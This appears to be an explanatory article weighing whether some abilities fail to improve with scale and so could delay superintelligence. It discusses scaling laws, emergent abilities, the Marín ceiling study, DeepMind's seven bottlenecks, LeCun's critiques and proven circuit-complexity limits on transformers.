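# Obstacles to near-term superintelligence: abilities that may not improve with scale

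## What is the argument that missing abilities could delay superintelligence?

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large expert organisations, across nearly all cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a rough threshold: the system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. No such system exists yet. Many forecasts that one will be built soon are based on scaling, which means improving a model by using more parameters, training data or computing power without changing its basic design. Scaling has worked well for years, and the forecasters expect the trend to continue.

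One objection is that the trend may leave something out. The argument has four premises, where X stands for whichever ability a critic has in mind:

1. Superintelligence, or an AI able to build it, needs X.
2. X does not improve, or improves far too slowly, when developers scale current models.
3. Tools, other strengths and sheer volume of work cannot substitute for X.
4. A design that supplies X will take years to find.

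If all four hold, general AI progress slows sharply for a period of years because X does not improve. Even then, Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year, if recent trends continue. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if AI gained no new abilities.

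Any one of the four premises could be false even if the other three are true, and later sections test them. For example, superintelligence may not need X. A system that reads diagrams badly might still do superb research, and if today's models can do enough AI research to find the missing design, their own lack of X hardly matters. Critics can answer this with a stronger version of their objection, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of this RAND report under human direction and review. In the stronger version, current designs can neither reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) nor invent the designs that would, because such inventions take conceptual leaps that the models cannot reliably make.

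Quantity might also make up for quality. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than before, and find it hard to deny that together they would be superintelligent, even if no single system had become smarter. But this thought experiment starts from human-level systems, so it doesn't apply if X is what keeps models below that level.

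The argument requires all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets about 41 per cent for the conclusion. But that figure is for a single ability X, and all four premises need to hold for only one ability. The usual candidates are visual reasoning, factual reliability, learning after training and forming new concepts.

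The argument also does not require scaling to stop working in general. Sarma and colleagues split the dispute over scaling, which they think is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting, into whether scaling will keep delivering gains and whether those gains are the ones that general intelligence needs. People on both sides expect test scores to keep rising, so rising scores do little to settle the dispute. Sarma and colleagues would instead check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more do better on tasks unlike anything in their training.

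### How developers make and run a language model

The dispute is mostly about language models built on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each list, and another step transforms each list separately. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

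The network's output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the transformer suits models of this size because its training can run in parallel.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. It is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as scale grows, mostly track the average of this error.

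A pretrained network only continues text. To make it a useful assistant, developers train it further on good examples of following instructions and on people's ratings of its answers. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the AI publication Transformer describes in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The model attempts tasks whose answers software can check, such as coding problems or mathematical proofs. Successful attempts earn a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

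These later stages used to be a small final part of training. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, these stages have started to use as much compute as pretraining, or even more. Anyone who claims that scaling doesn't improve an ability therefore has to specify which stage they mean. If an ability doesn't improve with larger pretraining runs, that is little evidence about whether it would improve with ten times as much reinforcement learning.

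After training, developers normally freeze the weights and release the model, so using it does not change it. If a user explains something on Monday, the explanation is only in the text the model is processing, and it will be gone on Tuesday unless some software has saved it.

Before answering, a model usually writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning it can build on. It also usually runs inside a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, notes and memory. The harness might let it search the web, run code, or keep a file of what it has tried.

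### Limits of the architecture, the training and the deployed system

A weakness can come from the architecture (the design of the network), from the way developers trained it, or from the deployed system, including its frozen weights and harness. Critics often say "architecture" when they mean one of the other two. The distinction affects forecasts because engineers can probably change a harness in weeks and a training recipe in months, while a new architecture has to beat the transformer at full scale before anyone will switch. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) asks a similar question about each limit it examines, namely whether work within the current paradigm can remove it or the gap is structural.

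Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the best-known critic of language models, has made one complaint that does concern the architecture. In an interview with the IIT Madras magazine Shaastra, *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he objected that a language model gets from input to output in a fixed number of computations. This is true of each token, because the model has the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one. But a model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning runs through all its layers a thousand times before it answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence could come soon and be disastrous, use this case in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that people used to say language models think in a single pass, and that long chains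 of reasoning have now made the models more able. The architectural limit remains, but the deployed system partly gets around it.

LeCun's other well-known argument is that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. A Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), reports his calculation. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes and describes as nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes.

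The arithmetic is right, but the comparison counts raw bytes, and much of what reaches the eye from one second to the next is repetition. Children born blind also grow up to reason well. Even if LeCun is right about text, the remedy could be different data, since transformers can also process images and video. His argument for replacing the design also depends on the claim that predicting raw data piece by piece, in any medium, is a poor way to learn how the world works.

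People also mistake fixed weights for a limit of the architecture. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, told the publication Transformer that language models alone cannot generate truly new ideas because their architecture and weights stay fixed after training. These two facts are separate, since a developer could update a transformer's weights every night without changing its architecture. Whether anyone can do so without damaging what the model already knows is an open research problem in training and deployment.

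Some researchers accept that a single model gains less and less from scale but still reject the pessimistic conclusion. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) argues that scaling one model does hit a bottleneck, and that systems of agents are the way past it. This means accepting much of the premise about scaling but rejecting the one about substitutes.

### DeepMind's seven bottlenecks

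Missing abilities are only one kind of obstacle. Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow the path from human-level AI to superintelligence:

- **Data wall:** developers run short of good training data.
- **Resource demand:** money, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough to continue scaling.
- **Insufficient neural paradigm:** large pretrained networks cannot reach AGI, even with further training, tools and a harness.
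- **Harder research:** each advance takes more effort once researchers have made the easy ones.
- **Abstraction barrier:** systems trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to form new ones.
- **Evaluation problem:** nobody knows how to measure general ability quickly and reliably once it is superhuman, so training loses its signal.
- **Deliberate slowdown:** accidents, misuse or public backlash lead to limits on AI development.

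They consider it an open question which of these would hold progress at a plateau for years and which would only slow it down. They also name something that might counteract each one. For example, research gets harder over time. Citing earlier work by economists, they note that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. But they estimate that effective computing power, which combines hardware and algorithmic gains, grows tenfold each year. If AI could do the research, a little over a year of that growth would be enough to run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost.

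Some of the bottlenecks depend on one another. Artificial researchers solve the problem of harder research only if they are good researchers, and the abstraction barrier is a reason to doubt that they will be. Of the bottlenecks listed, only the abstraction barrier and the insufficient paradigm directly describe a missing ability. The data wall is indirectly relevant, because an ability that would have improved with more data may stop improving when the data runs out. Expensive electricity or a regulatory cap could delay superintelligence even if no ability were missing.

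The DeepMind group's view of the current paradigm is close to the critics'. They write that there is "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe will not reach human-level AGI as it stands, and they name continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after the main training has ended) and more robust decision-making among the missing ingredients. Large numbers of researchers are already working on these gaps with frontier models, and unlike the critics, Genewein and colleagues think the paradigm may evolve fairly smoothly as developers add components to it. They do not rule out that some faults will require major changes. One possible example is hallucination, the confident production of false statements, which they connect to training data that does not label how uncertain each statement is.

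### LeCun's claim and the record of past obstacles

LeCun is much more skeptical of smooth evolution. In a 2025 interview, partly transcribed by the linguistics blog Language Log in *AMI not AGI?*, he said that making large language models bigger will not by itself produce human-level AI: "This is just not going to happen." The things he says are missing include models of how the world works, consistent memory, planning and reasoning. He repeated the case in an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, which the university reported in *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", and that at the very best researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. He has a stake in being right because AMI Labs, the startup he chairs,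 has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative.

Others made versions of this argument earlier. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay "Deep Learning is Hitting a Wall" was about why scaling would not get to AGI. In August 2024, Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* cited problems with reasoning, data and hallucinations as grounds to doubt that AGI would arrive by 2027. Kannegieter wrote that none of these problems was "inherently unsolvable" but that solving them would take new tools and more time, which is almost exactly the premise about years of delay.

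In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI researchers have overcome obstacles before. For decades computers could hardly tell a picture of a cat from one of a car, until the AlexNet network in 2012. They could not beat the best Go players until AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Chatbots were feeble until GPT-3 in 2020. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know whether any serious obstacles remain. They say that if some do, researchers will probably get past them, and that far more people are now trying. By their figures, private investment in AI was over twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012, and there were six times as many research teams.

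This record is good, but it gives mixed support for expecting superintelligence soon. AlexNet and AlphaGo both depended on new designs or new combinations of old ones, which is what LeCun says the field needs now. GPT-3 is better evidence for scaling, since it kept much the same design as GPT-2 but had over a hundred times as many parameters. Progress also took time. A computer first beat a top Go player 19 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The fact that past obstacles were eventually overcome doesn't show how long the next one will last. LeCun draws the opposite lesson from the same history, telling the Brown audience that in seventy years of AI, it has always been harder than people thought.

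Recent results narrow the choice of X, the missing ability. Genewein and colleagues' list of achievements from 2026 includes OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up under an outside force. The proof is not evidence about whether AI can stack a dishwasher, so LeCun's point about the physical world still stands. But critics can no longer choose mathematical reasoning in general as X. They have to name a narrower ability that such work does not require.

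Not everyone running the labs thinks that scale is enough, either. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in a podcast interview quoted by Transformer that existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation". He put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50 per cent.

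## What does it mean for an ability not to improve with scale?

The second premise is that some ability barely improves as developers scale their models. Scaling laws can't settle whether this is true, because they describe only how well a model predicts text. Its predictions can improve without a particular ability improving, and vice versa.

### The scaling law and its slow returns

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They then fitted this curve to the results:

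L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, meaning the average prediction error per token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- A/N^a is the penalty for having a network of limited size. The constant A sets how large the penalty is, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^b is the matching penalty for limited training text.
- E is the loss that would remain if both N and D were infinite.

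Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text, which measures how unpredictable language itself is. Nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is", so even a perfect predictor would have a loss of E. A loss of E is therefore not evidence that the model lacks anything.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, a ≈ 0.34 and b ≈ 0.28. The fitted E was about 1.69. The team that fitted the formula then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, most of which is the floor, E.

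Training a model takes roughly C = 6ND calculations, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text in tokens. If a developer splits growing compute between parameters and text in the best proportion, the penalties for limited parameters and limited text both shrink roughly as C to the power −0.15. Halving them takes about 90 times the compute, which is about two years of growth if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* estimates.

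An older law predicts more improvement from added compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.05. Under their law, 90 times Chinchilla's compute would lower its total loss by 20 per cent, while the newer law predicts a fall of only 6 per cent. The older law has no E, so in principle all of the loss is reducible. Halving the loss therefore means halving all of it, which takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

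In January 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord used the million-fold figure to describe what he called the scaling paradox, that AI has improved at an impressive rate but its returns to extra resources are terrible. By his figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Each step brought a clear improvement, but in most fields people would worry if every such improvement took 70 times the resources. Better algorithms don't remove the problem, because they divide the compute needed for every step by some constant, and the next step still needs 70 times as much as the last.

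Ord's resolution is mostly economic. Developers started with such small budgets that they could afford to multiply them several times, and the financial value of a model may rise much faster than its measured quality. He also takes the inefficiency as a hint that far better learners are possible, since people become intelligent without reading the whole internet. This only partly supports the critics, because if someone finds a design that learns more efficiently, it will have today's enormous data centres to run on, and progress could jump.

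### Small falls in loss and large gains in ability

The usual reply to Ord is that a small fall in loss can greatly improve a model's abilities. Chinchilla, an early example, used about the same compute as Gopher, an older DeepMind model with four times as many parameters but far less training text. The formula puts Gopher's loss at about 1.99, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's. But Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, with an average of 67.5 per cent.

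OpenAI has since published more dramatic figures. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wants developers to track log-perplexity, another name for the loss. 杨 (2026) reports the main numbers in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. GPT-3.5, at a log-perplexity of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason well in a chain of thought. At about 0.76, a model began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years.

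A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of 37 per cent on average (using the geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means 47 per cent. This probability therefore rose by only ten percentage points between the first ChatGPT and models that can do research mathematics, although developers also changed much else in that time. OpenAI measured these losses on its own held-out text, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94.

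The floor on the loss, set by the entropy of the test text, may explain some of this. According to 杨, Pachocki says that nobody knows this entropy, and that small falls in loss bring large gains as a model gets near it. If the floor were 0.6, to pick a number for illustration, the fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 would have cut the reducible part from 0.39 to 0.16, or by more than half. If the floor were zero, the same fall would be a cut of less than a quarter.

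Pretraining losses also show no sign of levelling off. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the company changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

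Another complaint is that the test text is computer code, on which newer models train more heavily. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. It measured the losses of 19 models with downloadable weights, and the results changed little whether the test text was code, web pages or something else.

### Why loss does not settle what a model can do

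OpenAI's chart also has a long flat stretch. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining. AI capabilities still improved quickly during those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks an index that combines many benchmarks, and the best score on it began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived.

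Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic and known for his work on loss, makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says it doesn't capture reinforcement learning at all. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower, at 137 against 149.

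Pretraining loss still helps predict how capable a model is. Ivanov found that a model's loss and release date together explain 90 per cent of the variation in its score on Epoch AI's index. But among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best score among all models with downloadable weights. On this evidence, roughly half of recent progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss, at least for these models.

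For a single ability the link can be much weaker, because the loss is an average over every token in the test text. Most tokens are routine, such as the second half of a common phrase or the bracket that closes a line of code. Suppose only one token in ten thousand depends on the ability to follow a long proof. If a model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, it has learned something important, but its average loss falls by only 0.0004. Researchers wouldn't notice this improvement from the loss, and they also wouldn't notice if the ability failed to improve while everything else did.

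The measure can also fail for trivial reasons. Ivanov notes that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite loss but could still be arbitrarily capable.

### Five ways an ability can respond to scale

To find out whether an ability scales, researchers have to test it directly on models of different sizes. The invented scores below show five possible results. Each column gives the scores of a model with ten times the scale of the one before.

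| What happens to the ability | 1× | 10× | 100× | 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Flat, then a sudden rise | 1% | 1% | 2% | 60% |
| Flat throughout | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Levelling off above zero error | 30% | 40% | 44% | 46% |
| Getting worse | 60% | 55% | 48% | 40% |

From the first two columns alone, nobody could tell whether a steady gain would continue or level off, or whether a flat line would stay flat or rise. Many claims about what AI will never do are based on about that much data.

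An ability can improve steadily and predictably with scale but still too slowly, which is Ord's worry applied to a single ability. If a score rises ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in scale, raising it from 60 to 95 per cent would take a further increase of about 3,000-fold.

Levelling off is hard to establish even with good data. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 40 to 32 per cent when its scale grows tenfold. A curve that falls towards zero and one that levels off at 10 per cent fit this result equally well. At 100 times the original scale, the two curves predict errors of 25.6 and 26.1 per cent, a difference too small to measure with a benchmark of ordinary size. Even at a million times the original scale, the predictions are only about four points apart. Some studies of vision models report fitted floors, but their values depend heavily on how far the measurements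 extend.

A score can also get worse with scale, which researchers call inverse scaling. This can happen, for example, if a larger model is better at learning and repeating a popular misconception. A score that falls across the sizes tested can still improve again at larger sizes.

The sudden rise is the strangest of the five, but simple arithmetic can produce it. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must go right. If the steps are independent and the model can't correct mistakes, its chance of completing the task is its success rate per step raised to the 20th power.

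| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising a model's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent per step halves its error rate, but a user who sees only the results of multi-step tasks still sees mostly failure. The model then seems to improve suddenly between 95 and 99 per cent. On longer tasks, the jump comes at a higher per-step accuracy. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right finishes a 200-step task only 13 per cent of the time. Real models can often notice and repair their mistakes, so these figures are only a guide, but per-step accuracy can improve for years while the completion rate barely changes.

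### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about such jumps for several years. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues published a survey of what they called emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On the tasks they collected, models scored at about chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. If abilities emerged this way, nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

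Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, the usual score gave credit only if every digit was right, much like a smaller version of the 20-step task. When they gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right, the same models improved much more smoothly.

Both sides had a point. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the correct answer, so for that person the jump is real. A forecaster would much rather have the smoother score, which can be used to see the jump coming. But that score can be hard to find beforehand. Correct digits are easy to count, but there is no obvious way to give a model partial credit for almost having an original idea.

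Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the dispute over scoring misses the deeper issue. On Havlík's view, abilities are emergent in the sense used in physics and biology, meaning that they belong to the network as a whole and can't be derived from the behaviour of its individual neurons. That may well be right, but a forecaster can't use it to predict whether or when the next ability will appear. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote when OpenAI published its losses that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

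Given this history, critics should be cautious about concluding that an ability that hasn't improved with scale never will. The history gives optimists little support either, because a jump in one ability doesn't guarantee a jump in another.

### Marín's flat mathematics scores

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) raises the possibility that some abilities never emerge at any scale, at least with a given architecture. Marín tested two families of openly available transformers, OPT and Pythia. The OPT models ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, a factor of 240. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, each with four possible answers, their accuracy stayed between 19.2 and 20.4 per cent at every size, while the loss fell by 31 per cent. The same models' accuracy on plain arithmetic rose from 2.4 to 31 per cent.

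Here, loss goes down and one ability improves while another doesn't change. This is not good evidence of a ceiling, for several reasons, although it seems at first to support the second premise.

The scores are below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, so the test mostly shows that these models could not do the questions at all. It cannot show whether the larger ones were any closer. The scores are also suspiciously alike. With 250 questions, 19.2 and 20.4 per cent are 48 and 51 correct answers, and seven models guessing independently would normally differ by more than three questions. A shared bias, such as nearly always choosing the same letter, could explain this.

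The fall in loss from 3.1 to 2.1 may not be evidence that the models learned any mathematics either. Marín writes that they learned to be confidently wrong, but they could have reduced the loss that much just by learning that a letter from A to D comes next. A model that gave each of the four letters a probability of 25 per cent would have a loss of 1.39. If Marín's figure covers only the answer itself, as the formula in the paper suggests, even the largest models did worse than that.

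Another part of the same paper reports quite different scores. In an experiment that swapped attention patterns between two OPT models, the MMLU scores before swapping were 50 per cent for the 2.7-billion-parameter model and 43.8 per cent for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. That is more than twice the supposed ceiling. All the MMLU scores here are multiples of one sixteenth, so the experiment may have used only 16 questions, which would make the scores very noisy. Still, the two sets of results are hard to reconcile, and Marín doesn't explain the difference.

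The models were also small and old. Within OPT and Pythia, the small and large models had about the same amount of training text, so Marín was testing the effect of N while D stayed fixed. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the penalty for limited text then stays the same however large the network becomes. Chinchilla, a transformer from the same year as OPT, was trained on far more text and scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, over three times Marín's figure. The comparison is loose because Chinchilla's score is an average across all subjects, not just mathematics. But the later OpenAI models that solved open problems in mathematics leave little doubt that transformers can get past 20 per cent on a school and college test.

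Marín acknowledges much of this, noting that the experiments date from January 2024, that current models are considerably more complex, and that the results describe particular models, not a failure of the whole approach. The paper's advice to people using OPT or Pythia to measure accuracy and not rely on loss is sensible, but its title overstates the evidence.

### What a sound claim of non-scaling has to show

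A sound claim that an ability does not improve with scale has to specify what the researchers scaled, which in Marín's study was only the number of parameters. It also has to be based on tests across a wide range of model sizes, up to the best models available. A lack of improvement up to 30 billion parameters is little evidence of how models trained with thousands of times the compute would perform.

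The test must be able to detect progress. In the 20-step task, a model that gets 80 per cent of the steps right has nearly a one-in-three chance of failing all of 100 attempts, and it would then look no different from a model that can't do the task at all. Scoring each step separately would show the difference. The test also needs enough questions. With 250 questions and scores near 20 per cent, chance alone can easily produce a gap of seven percentage points between two equally good models. With 2,500 questions, that gap shrinks to about two points.

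The failures must also come from a lack of the ability itself. If 4 per cent of the official answers to a test are wrong, scores will level off at 96 per cent even if models answer every question correctly. Models can also fail because they misread the instructions or put the answer in the wrong format. Marín's arithmetic test rules out another explanation, a general fault in the larger models, because the same models improved at arithmetic while their mathematics scores stayed flat. It would also help to show that people can do the task under the same conditions.

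The most convincing evidence would be a successful prediction. Researchers would fit a curve to results from smaller models, publish the floor it implies with a margin of error, and then test a much larger model. Such predictions are difficult even for average loss, which is about the smoothest quantity in the field. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula, the standard scaling law for loss, to smaller training runs and found that it predicted larger ones poorly, and that the predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. A floor fitted to a handful of scores on one benchmark needs a much wider margin of error.

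## Has anyone proved that current models cannot do certain things?

Theorists have proved several limits on transformers. Such proofs are needed to show that today's models will always fail at a task, because a benchmark can only show that they fail now. The strongest results concern what a transformer can compute in one pass through its layers, which is the fixed amount of computation that LeCun criticizes.

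### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some bits (zeros and ones) into a single bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps have to happen one after another. Two classes of problems matter here:

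- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. Their gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs.
- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, so that doubling the input adds only a fixed number of steps. Their gates are AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs each.

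In both classes, the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n². Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. TC0 includes many problems, such as sorting and whole-number multiplication and division, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025).

Without a chain of thought, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains the proof, which replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit of fixed depth. The model has a fixed number of layers, so the combined circuit also has fixed depth. The circuit needs majority gates because attention averages over many tokens. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits for an input of n tokens. If the number of bits doesn't grow with the input,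 the transformer is weaker still.

### Tracking five shuffled objects

The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside TC0 is keeping track of five objects as someone shuffles them. Suppose A, B, C, D and E start in positions 1 to 5, and there are three moves:

1. Swap positions 1 and 2, which gives B A C D E.
2. Move the first three objects one place to the right, with the third going to the front, which gives C B A D E.
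3. Swap positions 3 and 5, which gives C B E D A.

A ends up in position 5. If the third move came first, A would end up in position 3, so the order matters.

A model can track some shuffles by counting. If the only move were to swap positions 1 and 2, it could count the swaps, since an even number puts everything back. With up to four objects, any shuffle can be reduced to more elaborate kinds of counting, which majority gates can do in fixed depth, but nobody knows how to do this for five. In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a transformer that could do it in one pass for any number of moves would show that TC0 equals NC1.

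But a circuit can combine moves instead of going through them one at a time. It can merge moves 1 and 2 into a single shuffle, do the same with moves 3 and 4, and so on, then keep combining the results in pairs until one shuffle is left. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 moves and 18 for 256,000. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a context window, which is the most text a model can process at once. A network with a hundred layers might well have room for 18 rounds, and a few more layers would double the number of moves it could handle. The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't prove that a large model must fail on any shuffle that fits in its window.

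Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a related limit without assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. They studied chains of lookups, in which the answer to each lookup determines where to look next. A transformer with L layers can do L lookups in a row only if its width (roughly, how many numbers it keeps for each token) grows as a power of the input length. One more layer, or a chain of thought, makes such tasks exponentially easier.

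### TC0 versus NC1 after the AI proofs of 2026

The argument about five objects assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different, which *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes as widely believed but unproven. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P, the class of problems an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time. If the two are equal, a single pass through a wide enough transformer could solve any problem in P.

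AI has settled many famous questions about circuits in 2026, but apparently not whether TC0 and NC1 are different. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture from the 1970s, VP ≠ VNP. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, this means that circuits that add and multiply numbers need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent, a particular sum of products of the numbers in a matrix. The result doesn't separate TC0 from NC1, which are classes of problems for circuits that work on bits.

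The next day OpenAI posted a paper on matrix multiplication, and two outside researchers noticed that it contained a new result about circuits that work on bits. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that this result is the first proof that the circuits for a non-trivial problem must grow faster than the input size n, by a power of log n. Separating TC0 from NC1 would take much more, because someone would have to prove that fixed-depth circuits for some problem in NC1 must grow faster than any polynomial. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the company's October results, includes work on circuits of depth three but nothing on separating TC0 from NC1. *Applicative theories can count* (2026), a logic paper from November, still describes that question as open.

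The question of whether TC0 and NC1 differ may not stay open for long. *TC0 wires*, a page from an online tracker of open problems, describes one possible route to a proof. A majority circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1 + c^−d) connections, where c is about 2.41, to tell whether an input of n bits has an odd number of ones. Proving the same kind of bound for every c above 1, for a problem as hard as tracking five objects, would show that TC0 and NC1 differ.

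TC0 could still turn out to equal NC1, and the shuffling example would then no longer show any limit. Even conjectures that many theorists rely on can be wrong. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### What chain of thought changes

Even if TC0 and NC1 differ, a model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. In the shuffling example, it can write the new order on a short line after each move, first BACDE, then CBADE, then CBEDA, so a thousand moves take a thousand lines. Each line depends only on the line before it and the next move, so a fixed number of layers is enough to produce it.

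Writing out intermediate steps works for far more than shuffles. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer that writes T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates, as long as T grows only polynomially. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that transformers that write polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P.

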